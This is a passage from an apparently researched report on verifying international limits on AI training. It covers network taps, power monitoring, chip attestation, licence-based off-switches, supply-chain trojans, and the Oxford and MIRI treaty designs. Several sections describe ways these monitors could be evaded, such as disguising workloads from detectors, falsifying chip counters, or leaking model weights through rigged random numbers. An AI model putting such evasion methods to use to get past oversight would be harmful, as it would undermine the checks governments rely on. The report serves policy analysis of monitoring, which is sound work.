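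At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day, so inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once. That is reasonable for large runs, which should be recognizable by the number of chips involved, their steady heavy use and the way they communicate, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. No one has yet tested this approach on a cluster. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, and he did not test a prover that adjusts its disguise to beat the detector.

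Both current experiments used Amodo Design's hosted H200, a plug-in card with its own power cable. Most chips in large training clusters sit on a shared circuit board and have no such cable, so inspectors would need to find another place to measure.

### What each method can prove

| | Bandwidth limits | Power readings | Taps with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier learns | Amount and timing of traffic | Electricity use, and possibly details of the model | Hashes, and the result of checks in a secure cluster |
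| Equipment | Slow cables or a limiter on every outside link | A few meters per site, or a sensor on every chip | Taps, storage and a verification cluster |
| Readiness | Small prototypes, perhaps a year from secure use | Meters exist, chip sensors tested on single chips | Prototypes, with traffic analysis between chips unsolved |
| Best evidence it can give | Separate groups did not exchange the data that ordinary training needs | Idle chips were idle, or a chip's activity resembled the declared work | A recorded answer came from the declared model |

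Bandwidth limits are the least intrusive of the three because the traffic can stay encrypted. Companies also have some experience with them. Anthropic already limits the data leaving its systems to make its models harder to steal, but it has no reason to sabotage the limiter, since it wants to protect its own weights.

Detailed power readings may reveal sensitive information about a model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier studies in which attackers used physical signals from chips to work out a model's structure and even its weights. But their own classifier did nearly as well when they kept only one measurement in 256, so inspectors could probably use slower sensors that reveal less.

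Monitoring software for a bandwidth limit needs no new equipment, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that it takes a couple of person-weeks to install. A secure version would cost more, and there is no good published price for it or for fitting sensors to every chip. Network taps would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of a data centre if placed at its edge and up to 1.5 per cent if placed between the chips, not counting guards and storage. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the initial verification hardware for Plan A at single-digit billions of dollars, and *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology will take one to two years to prepare.

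Tight bandwidth limits look like the best choice for a temporary halt to large training runs, since states could have them in place while they were still developing taps. They are much less useful for enforcing a rule about which models a company may run, because traffic volume can't distinguish an approved model from a forbidden one, and nobody has shown that power readings can do so reliably when someone is trying to cheat. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post that sets out the same architecture as Cankaya's overview, argues that even accurately separating training from inference would not rule out covert development. The verifier still needs a record of the data to check individual answers, and Cankaya's overview keeps resource accounting as an additional defence.

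## Can the chips be trusted to report on themselves?

Verifiers would need fewer outside instruments if AI chips kept reliable records of their own work. Current chips have some of the necessary parts. An H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses and network traffic, and it can sign statements about itself, called attestations, using the same kind of secret key as location checks. But if someone has tampered with a counter, the chip will sign the false reading just as it would a correct one.

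| What the chip attests to | Evidence | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Its identity | Signature on a fresh random number | In use, and the basis of location checks |
| The software it loaded | Signed hashes of the software | In use for cloud security, not yet secure enough for a treaty |
| The amount of work it did | Signed readings from protected counters | Counters exist, but protecting them needs research |
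| Its permission to run | A regulator's signed licence, which the chip checks | Detailed designs only |

### What current chips can record

A dishonest program that loads early can falsify everything that happens later, so the evidence has to start when someone switches the chip on. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how this works:

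1. **Secure boot.** The chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware (the low-level code that runs it) and loads nothing unsigned. Some chips also reject old versions, which may have known flaws.
2. **Trusted execution.** The server sets up a protected area that its owner should not be able to read or change. The hardware keys sign a record of the software that the machine loaded first.
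3. **Signed workload record.** A temporary key signs all the code and data that the machine loads afterwards. An auditor who receives the full logs can compare them with the signatures and work out what the machine did.

Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, are developing signed records to show how a model was trained. The auditor has to see the developer's code and data, unless software inside the protected area checks them and reports only whether the job passed. A developer could also avoid the system by training a forbidden model with ordinary software that signs nothing, so a verifier would need signed records for nearly all of a chip's working time.

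Nvidia's version, Confidential Computing, is meant to protect cloud customers' data, even from the company that owns the servers. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne found that the early release worked only within a single server. Nvidia said in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin racks would extend the protection to all 72 GPUs in each rack. Verifying a large training run would still require combining records from many racks.

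Under a treaty, the chips' owner is the party being checked and has years of unsupervised access to them. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND finding that the H100's security features do not protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack. Researchers have also repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an older trusted execution system. Ansari therefore rates attestation based on such features as near-term for commercial use but still in need of research for treaties. The H100's existing counters would be the cheapest way to measure work but the weakest against a determined cheat, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and anyone who controls the firmware can access them.

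### A second processor to watch the first

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose giving the job to a separate, much simpler processor. Their design, flexHEG, seals this "guarantee processor" and the AI chip in one enclosure. The guarantee processor's design would be public, so rival governments could examine it without seeing the AI chip's trade secrets. Its software could change as the rules changed, but only with signatures from the parties named in the agreement.

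To check a limit on training, each guarantee processor would count the operations behind every intermediate result and attach a signed receipt before the result went to another chip. Suppose three groups of chips contributed 2, 3 and 4 × 10^24 operations to a model. The processors would add these up to 9 × 10^24 and report to the verifier only that the total was below 10^25. They would have to avoid counting the same work twice and detect whether a developer had disguised the results of an unrecorded computation as training data. Petrie and colleagues call detecting such disguised results an open but probably solvable problem.

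Baker and colleagues proposed using power meters to account for compute. Receipts for declared jobs, together with records of idle time, could also support this accounting by counting compute directly instead of estimating it from electricity use.

Petrie and Aarne favour placing the guarantee processor where all data enters and leaves, so that it does not have to rely on what the AI chip reports. The easiest place is probably the network card, which operators can already replace with another company's product. The processor could read parts of the AI chip's memory and repeat a small sample of the chip's calculations. To do this, it would ideally have about half a per cent of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

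A network card, however, misses traffic on the faster links inside a server or rack. Moving the guarantee processor closer to the chip would cover those links, but it would have to handle much more data. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends towards the wider network would take computation equal to 0.5 per cent of the chip's capacity, compared with 3 per cent for the fast links between GPUs and 11 per cent for the chip's memory traffic.

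A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which is enough for finding out what the chips did. A tamper-responding enclosure also erases the secret keys or destroys the chip, for example by blowing tiny fuses. An agreement would need the tamper-responding kind if the chips were supposed to enforce rules on an owner who no longer cared about being caught. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests deriving the key from physical measurements of the enclosure itself. Breaking in would then change the measurements and make the key unrecoverable, even with the power off.

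Sealing an AI chip in an enclosure is difficult because a B200 gives off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, and the coolant has to get in and out. An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to design, but technicians would have to open it more often for repairs. IBM and Private Machines sell small security processors with the highest American certification for physical protection, and nobody has publicly broken the current models. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available.

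Their plan for a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million. The estimates for its four parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, before the work of combining them. If the parts fitted existing machines easily, deployment could follow in two to four years. Building the system into new AI chips would take much longer:

1–4 years to change the designs + 2.7–3.9 years to displace older chips = 3.7–7.9 years

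The hope in 2025 was for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks out of reach. One prototype measures a chip's power use in detail, but Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured the full design or tested it against physical attack. A new laboratory at Oxford planned to release its first design for governance hardware in late 2026, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab*.

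### Chips that stop without a licence

A guarantee processor is a single target, and an attacker who defeats it controls the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would instead scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each controls some simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works like this:

1. When the chip starts, the block's allowance of operations is zero, so its part of the chip does not work.
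2. The block generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and adds to its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the function stops until a new licence arrives.

The authority never has to send an "off" signal, which a smuggler could easily block. The random number prevents the owner from using an old licence again. Petrie assumes about 36 trillion earlier licences across a million chips. With 128-bit numbers, the chance that a new number matches any of them is

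36 × 10^12 / 2^128 ≈ 10^−25

The blocks would take up little space. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, or nearly 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, the share of its 80 billion transistors is

10,000 × 40,000 / (80 × 10^9) = 0.5 per cent

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions beside them, and then do the same on every other chip. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with a billion-dollar budget that aims to unlock 10,000 chips or more. Resisting a government that works openly on chips it already holds is a more ambitious goal. The design also mixes several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not defeat them all.

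The random numbers could themselves be used to leak data. At 16 bytes per block, a chip with 10,000 blocks sends out 160 kilobytes for each licence. A data centre with 100,000 such chips and two licences a day would send 32 gigabytes of random-looking data daily. If someone had rigged the number generators, they could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in about a month. Petrie's own estimate of about 10 kilobytes per chip fits a design with closer to 1,000 blocks, which would leak about ten times more slowly.

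Petrie's blocks have not been built, and chip companies would need years to add them. A simpler version could use the security hardware already on chips. RAND researchers have described GPUs that drop to 1 per cent of their normal speed when a licence expires, and Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Such a lock would be quicker to introduce, but it would again give attackers a single target.

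### Why should a rival believe the chip?

All of these designs assume that the finished chip matches its published description. A government that buys its rival's chips has to consider that someone may have added a hidden function, such as a way to leak data or shut the chip down. When a government inspects its rival's chips, it has to consider that the manufacturer may have built in a way to falsify the reports.

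In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examine threats to a chip during its design and manufacture, and the existing countermeasures. They find that no single technique gives enough protection. The table shows why, and adds delivery as a last stage.

| Stage | What could go wrong | Possible check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The designer, or a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks, adds a hidden function | Independent experts review the design | A function disguised as an innocent mistake |
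| Transfer to the factory | Someone alters the design files or the masks | Compare the masks with the approved design | Anything already hidden in that design |
| Manufacture | The factory departs from the layout or the process | Take sampled chips apart and image them | Changes that leave the visible layout intact |
| Packaging and delivery | Someone swaps the chip or leaves out a security part | Seals, cameras, serial numbers, working tests | Collusion among the staff who do the checking |

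*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) explains that a chip's designer must trust the factory to follow the layout and every process step exactly. Companies in the supply chain can check one another's work to some extent, but these checks fail if the companies collude. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) grades the danger by which companies collude. A state that controlled the whole supply chain could order all of them to collude.

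Ordinary testing is little help, because it shows whether a chip does what it should, not whether it does anything else. A hidden function can stay dormant until it receives a particular signal. If that signal is one specific 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second could need

2^64 / 10^9 ≈ 1.8 × 10^10 seconds

or about 585 years. A software update may not remove such a function even if someone finds it.

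Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks on the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. Neutral organisations would do the verification, and companies would share manufacturing data while protecting their secrets. For AI governance, concentrating on the guarantee processor would make sense, as it is far smaller than an AI chip.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting only when at least two agree, so that a back door in one could not falsify a report by itself. Another option is reprogrammable chips, whose regular structure may be easier to inspect. These measures reduce the trust that rivals need, whereas Cankaya's network gateway tries to avoid jointly trusted processors.

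### What a microscope can establish

To audit a delivery of chips, inspectors could choose some at random, grind or etch away their layers one at a time, and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Software would join the images and compare the result with the approved design. The process would destroy the sampled chips, so inspectors could draw only statistical conclusions about the rest.

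The arithmetic is the same as for missing chips. If a manufacturer has altered 1 per cent of the chips, perhaps those meant for one customer, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. At about $30,000 a chip, the sample would cost about $9 million, which a government could afford. If the manufacturer has altered every chip, a sample of one is enough, as long as the inspectors recognise the change.

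Imaging is the harder part. EDFA (2025), a trade magazine on the analysis of faulty electronics, reports that removing the layers of a complete chip remains a significant challenge. An example in EDFA shows one layer of a 10-nanometre chip in an image that covers about 64 by 50 micrometres. Covering one layer of an H100's 814 square millimetres would take

814 / (0.064 × 0.050) ≈ 254,000 such images

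and the chip has more than a dozen layers. Inspecting 300 complete chips this way would be a huge undertaking. Auditors could more realistically examine the whole of a small guarantee processor and only selected areas of the AI chip, but an adversary who could guess the areas would hide the change elsewhere.

X-rays may eventually let inspectors examine chips without destroying them. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* describes a method that can distinguish details of 4 nanometres in three dimensions. Before a treaty could rely on this method, someone would still have to show that it can image whole AI chips in a reasonable time.

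Even perfect images would show only that a chip's visible structure matches its design. They would not reveal a malicious function that the designers included, and probably not a change in the chemical treatment of the silicon. They also would not detect firmware loaded later or chips swapped after the audit. Scher and Thiergart point out that the same doubts apply to a jointly trusted data centre for replaying computations. They think it could take years of collaboration before both sides had confidence in its hardware, although several layers of ordinary security might be enough.

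### Evidence of tampering instead of perfect protection

Ansari argues that nobody should expect governance hardware to be tamper-proof, and distinguishes three kinds of adversary. A company that wants to avoid reporting rules will mostly look for weaknesses in software, which existing security features can address. A well-funded criminal group might attack some chips physically, so defences need to make this more expensive than complying. A state can defeat almost any protection on a single chip, but doing so thousands of times would be slow and hard to conceal. Defences against states should therefore aim to ensure that interference leaves traces inspectors can find later.

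Nuclear safeguards work in a similar way. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals, cameras, records and visits so that it will probably detect a country diverting uranium, though it cannot physically prevent the diversion.

The approach suits large AI training runs because they need so many chips. If each enclosure held one chip, an owner who wanted to free 2,900 chips in a fleet of 100,000 from monitoring would have to open 2.9 per cent of the enclosures. Inspectors who examined about 100 enclosures at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that had been opened. The method would fail if the owner could open and reseal enclosures without a trace, and Petrie and Aarne note that someone has apparently done this with some Cold War seals. A flaw that let software falsify every chip's reports would be worse, because inspectors would have no broken seals to find.

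Supply-chain sabotage also gets round this defence, because one change at the factory can affect every chip while leaving the enclosure intact. Ansari considers such sabotage the more serious threat from states.

Ansari also thinks that time is running out. Governments can require new features in nearly all advanced chips only while a few companies make them, and China is building its own chip industry. Ansari estimates that development would take 18 months to four years and sufficiently wide deployment another four. Work that began in April 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, the period of concentrated manufacturing ends around 2032, and only the fastest schedule would finish by then. In the optimistic scenario, it ends around 2036.

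The two closing dates are rough scenarios rather than detailed forecasts, and manufacturing disperses gradually. Huawei's chips, for example, are already outside the supply chain that the US government can influence. A mechanism that depended on American pressure would miss them today, but they could still be covered after 2036 if China had agreed to the mechanism.

### The H20 dispute and the power to switch chips off

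China has already accused Nvidia of including the kind of hidden function that such mechanisms might introduce. In July 2025 its cyberspace regulator summoned the company over alleged back-door risks in the H20, a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

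Nvidia answered that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they should not have kill switches either, because hackers and hostile states would eventually exploit them. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in access for the authorities. Researchers soon found flaws in the chip. Reber accepted optional software that the user controls, such as a service for finding a lost phone. Nvidia's own tracking software fits that description less well now that the company plans to make many foreign customers use it.

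Nvidia cannot easily prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no hidden circuitry, and its customers have no practical way to check. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank IFP, argues that verification features would let the United States export chips more widely with less risk. The same features could also lead Chinese buyers to choose Huawei instead.

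Under a licensing system, whoever held the signing keys could stop another country's AI services by refusing to renew its licences, within days if the licences were short-lived. Someone who stole the keys could unlock every chip, and destroying the keys could permanently disable them all. Petrie recommends keeping secure backups, using different keys for different batches, and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence.

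Sharing control of the chips among governments creates political problems. If five governments hold keys and any three can issue a licence, a thief has to steal three keys, but three governments can together switch off the chips of the other two. If all five must sign, any one of them can stop everybody's chips by refusing. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement for these reasons, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no power to shut down a reactor remotely.

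Petrie and colleagues offer a less threatening version of flexHEG, which only produces signed records and lets the owner decide whether to share them. They argue that this would give governments no new coercive power. It would have to omit compulsory firmware updates as well as licences, because a chip that stops working without an update gives whoever signs the firmware the same leverage as a licence issuer. Inspectors would learn of a forbidden training run from its records, or from a gap in them, but the chips would not stop it.

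## How would an agreement combine these checks, and would rival governments accept it?

Every check described so far leaves a gap, so an agreement would have to combine several of them and give someone the authority to act on the results. Two published designs are detailed enough to compare. Harack and colleagues at Oxford published theirs in July 2025, and MIRI published its draft treaty that November.

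### Two complete designs

Harack and colleagues leave the rule to negotiators and ask how a state could show that its data centres had followed it. They deliberately assume the worst case, in which developers can split training between small sites at little cost, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and the treaty covers that work too.

Their scheme has two main parts. Simple devices in each data centre's network hash the traffic, much as Cankaya's taps would. A neutral data centre, which the rival states build, maintain and guard together, replaces Cankaya's verification cluster. It checks the records and releases only the results. The verifier can keep its tests there secret so that nobody can prepare. Inspectors also examine the hardware in every data centre and keep monitoring it, so that no traffic bypasses the devices.

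A state might find a shared centre harder to accept than a cluster in its own building, because it would have to send its secrets off its own premises. The centre's location would also matter, because whoever controlled the site could seize the machines if the agreement collapsed.

Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could design, build and install the network devices in perhaps several months of concentrated work. The devices do not need the most advanced chips, so the two sides could make them together in an older factory. Another version of the scheme gets its hashes from the confidential-computing features that some AI chips already have. States could run both versions at once, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the evidence from the other. The neutral data centre is further off. Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for it as an open research task, and they expect the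 whole system to take a few years of serious effort.

MIRI's Scher and colleagues wrote for governments that could not wait that long. Their draft agreement would stop work towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task), possibly for decades. It would limit training runs to 10^24 operations. For any run between 10^22 and that limit, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could add at most 10^23 operations of further training to existing models. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms and chips, so that progress does not undermine the limits.

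Within 120 days, each state would bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, while owners of small clusters might have to move them and use them remotely. States would update their registers every 90 days and announce each chip transfer 14 days ahead. At the sites, the technical body could use resident inspectors, cameras, power and network readings, and replays of declared jobs. If the body decided that these checks could not rule out forbidden work, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would make sure they stayed off.

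That rule gives owners a strong reason to help with verification. Based on the earlier figures for a busy text service, a site with 100,000 H100s would lose about $26 million each day it stood idle.

| | Oxford scheme | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Negotiators choose, and it could cover both training and use of AI | No training above 10^24 operations, approval from 10^22, limits on research |
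| Main checks | Hashes of network traffic, tests in a neutral data centre, hardware inspections | Chips in declared sites under continuous checks, challenge inspections elsewhere |
| Who runs them | The rival states, through shared facilities | A technical body under a US-Chinese council, plus each country's own inspectors and intelligence agencies |
| Preparation | Perhaps months for the network devices, up to five years for the whole system | 120 days to gather the chips, then years of work on better instruments |
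| If the checks fall short | Negotiators decide | Chips stay off |

An agreement made in December 2026 would have to start with something close to MIRI's version, because inspectors, cameras, satellites and power switches already exist, while most taps, replay systems and secure chips are still prototypes or designs. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reaches the same conclusion. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and verification tools would later let them restart.

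The Oxford equipment could therefore follow as a second stage of the same agreement. Scher and colleagues also hope that chips will eventually monitor themselves well enough to replace resident inspectors. They think developing the monitoring mechanisms would take two to five years, and fitting them to existing chips another one or two, provided those chips have already been located.

### What an alarm is worth

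Any of these systems will sometimes accuse the innocent. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites, all of them compliant, and 1 per cent of such checks give a false alarm. The expected number of false suspicions is

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

and the chance of getting through the whole round without one is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A government that treated each alarm as proof of cheating would be making accusations from the first week.

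If one more site really is cheating, and the check has a nine in ten chance of catching it, inspectors can expect 10 false alarms and 0.9 true ones. Any particular alarm then has only about an 8 per cent chance of being real. That chance is much higher if a second check, with the same error rates but a different method, also flags the site.

| Rule for suspicion | Expected false suspicions | Expected true ones | Chance that a suspicion is real |
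|---|---|---|---|
| One failed check | 10 | 0.9 | 8% |
| Two failed checks | 0.1 | 0.81 | 89% |

However, the chance of missing the cheat rises from 10 per cent to 19. The improvement also depends on the two checks failing for unrelated reasons. If a software fault makes an honest replay fail, it will probably make the next replay fail too. A power reading or an inspection of the cabling would be a better second check than another replay.

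If all 1,000 sites were in one country, checking them monthly would produce about 120 false alarms a year. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any country, so inspectors would have to resolve most alarms by simpler means, such as repeating the measurement or asking for maintenance records.

The parties should also decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and what its consequences will be, as War on the Rocks proposes for its example treaty. Otherwise they will argue about the standard of proof during a crisis, when each side has a stake in the answer. Harack and colleagues would have negotiators choose whether people judge every case or only those where the automatic checks are inconclusive.

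The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. This makes enforcement simpler, but it puts a careless company in the same category as a secret state programme. The draft is a little more lenient towards governments that disclose violations. A state that discovers a forbidden run on its territory has to stop and report it, and the technical body may then let the run resume.

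### Responses short of force

Between an alarm and an attack on a data centre there are many possible steps. The MIRI draft spells them out in unusual detail.

| Response | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Question | One member asks another to explain | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to answer |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors acceptable to both countries enter a suspected site | Access within 24 hours of the council's decision |
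| Suspension | Owners switch chips off and inspectors confirm it | No deadline |
| Penalties | The council orders extra monitoring, makes the state give up hardware or calls for sanctions | No deadline |
| Withdrawal | A departing state gives up its large chip clusters | 12 months' notice |

During the 24 hours before a challenge inspection, foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That would make it hard to remove servers, but not hard to erase the data on them.

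The deadlines are shorter than the 10 days the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for much of this procedure, allows for an answer, but they are still too long for a large data centre. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 29,000 H100s perform 10^24 operations in a day, so they could reach the draft's limit five times over before an answer was due. Only people and instruments already at the site could stop them in time. Questions work better for a small hidden cluster, since 290 H100s would need about 100 days to reach the limit. A member with good evidence could also skip the question and request an inspection immediately.

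The voting rule is a more serious weakness. The council that approves inspections and penalties starts with two members, the United States and China, and it acts only when both agree. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own soil or a penalty against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it.

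Both governments would still have their own intelligence, and the technical body would have to pass them everything it learned. But a government that found a violation and was then vetoed would have few peaceful options. It could impose its own sanctions and visa bans, or appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China also have vetoes. The draft permits sabotage as a last resort. Taking away the suspect's vote would prevent it from blocking action, but in a council of two it would also let the rival order inspections at will, up to the limit of 20 a year.

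Withdrawal would also be hard to police. A departing state would have to destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over during its year of notice. A state leaving to build forbidden AI would have a strong incentive to refuse. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger precautions that they left out of the draft, such as switches that let each side permanently disable the other's clusters, or placing important data centres in third countries.

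### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven, and the two governments failed to agree. On-site inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also use the visits to spy.

War on the Rocks points out that neither number of inspections came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. A rough calculation shows why science could not settle how many inspections were enough. If there were 70 unexplained tremors a year and one was a bomb, three random inspections would reach it about 4 per cent of the time, and seven would reach it 10 per cent of the time. The governments also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty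 they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

Better instruments can make such disputes worse in AI, according to War on the Rocks. The argument builds on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that arms control is so rare because the access that reassures one side also shows it the other side's weak points. The problem is worst where satellites and spies are not enough to check compliance and where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building.

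Vaynman and Tristan Volpe also compare missile silos with fermenters. A silo is large, stays where it is and has one purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. States have agreed to count missiles, but the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of inspections. Data centres fall in between, because they are as visible as silos but, like fermenters, have both civilian and military uses.

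AI also complicates an agreement, because software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at extracting secrets from harmless-looking data. A rival could infer how often a laboratory runs experiments from a series of simple compliance reports, or how reliable a country's computing is from records of chip failures. A government has to consider what its rival will be able to infer from the stored reports in ten years, with software that does not exist yet. If it releases less data to protect itself, it leaves more uncertainty, which opponents of the treaty at home can use to demand further checks.

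War on the Rocks proposes a remedy it calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The article concedes that whether this is possible against a determined government is still conjecture.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, finding that states could verify many agreements on AI without speculative technology. Their finding covers several kinds of agreement, so it is easy to overstate.

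| Agreement | Could states verify it now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in data centres | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

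The agreements that states could verify today are mostly about cooperation and resemble existing deals on nuclear energy or joint research. Limits on training belong to the fourth row. For these limits, the Oxford scheme is largely an attempt to build the filter called for in War on the Rocks, using a neutral data centre that releases only results.

It would not remove the trade-off entirely, because even a plain "pass" can reveal something if it arrives after every experiment. States could release results in batches, and Harack and colleagues treat the length of the delay as something to negotiate. But if results came out every three months, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^25 forbidden operations before anyone found out.

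Military data centres are the hardest case. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres in containers, which inspectors could examine before an army moved them to a secret location. They also advise states not to put AI chips beside other sensitive equipment, so that inspections reveal less. MIRI's draft would allow more automatic checks and fewer foreign visitors at such sites, but Scher and colleagues admit that other members might consider this unfair.

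Past treaties included compromises of this kind. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh large vehicles leaving the factories and X-ray some of them, but could not go inside. Under the 1991 START treaty, Washington and Moscow gave each other almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the equipment to play it back.

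The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Taiwan is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits the agency's inspectors under a special arrangement. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, since most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan.

These cases show that rival governments have opened very secret sites to each other. They are weaker evidence that a company would let foreign inspectors near the models it makes money from, or that such an arrangement would last. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it.

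According to War on the Rocks, both sides must want the agreement, and no instrument can make them want it. Two rivals who both expect AI to keep advancing and doubt that a small lead will last may value early warning of each other's training runs. But if the leader thinks its lead could become permanent, it gains little from being watched.

### Abuse and concentrated power

A system that can detect a forbidden training run also shows officials who is training what. Under MIRI's draft, officials would hold a list of all large chip clusters, read the code and data for medium-sized runs, and follow the careers of some researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences, so the number of people under observation would depend heavily on which researchers officials chose to follow. Governments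 would have to punish banned research, and the technical body could redefine what is banned.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of authoritarian abuse but think the present course is worse. They expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in existence. This argument will persuade people who think superintelligence is close and that its makers could control it. Others will think the agreement would certainly reduce freedom, and will doubt the danger it is meant to prevent.

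The draft contains several guardrails:

- Emergency changes to the computing limits or the research rules lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them.
- The council can dismiss the head of the technical body, who may serve at most two four-year terms.
- Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away from a training site.
- A researcher's home government may supervise interviews by foreign officials.
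- Whistleblowers get confidential channels, asylum and protection from reprisals, and no contract can oblige them to stay silent.

Most of these rules protect the United States and China from each other, and other countries get much less protection. Other countries may join council debates by invitation, but the two founders can amend the treaty without them, limit the world's production of AI chips and refuse chips to countries that don't join. The draft also lets the technical body adopt remote off-switches, which two governments could use to shut down a third country's AI services. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council would act faster and fairly reflects who leads in AI. The draft allows more members, but only existing members could admit them.

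The Oxford scheme would expose less to officials, because computers do most of the checking. But the verifier's secret tests create a different weakness, because a hostile government could write a test that copies valuable data and present it as a check for violations. Harack and colleagues propose developing ways to show that a secret test does what its owner claims and nothing else, though they accept that these may never be perfect.

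### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The two governments are discussing a far more modest arrangement than either design. They agreed to start talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned in July that disputes over intentions, access and verification could easily disrupt the talks. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

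Days later, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed both measures as part of an eight-point consensus. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

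Experts who spoke to VOA expected notifications and little more. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations would allow.

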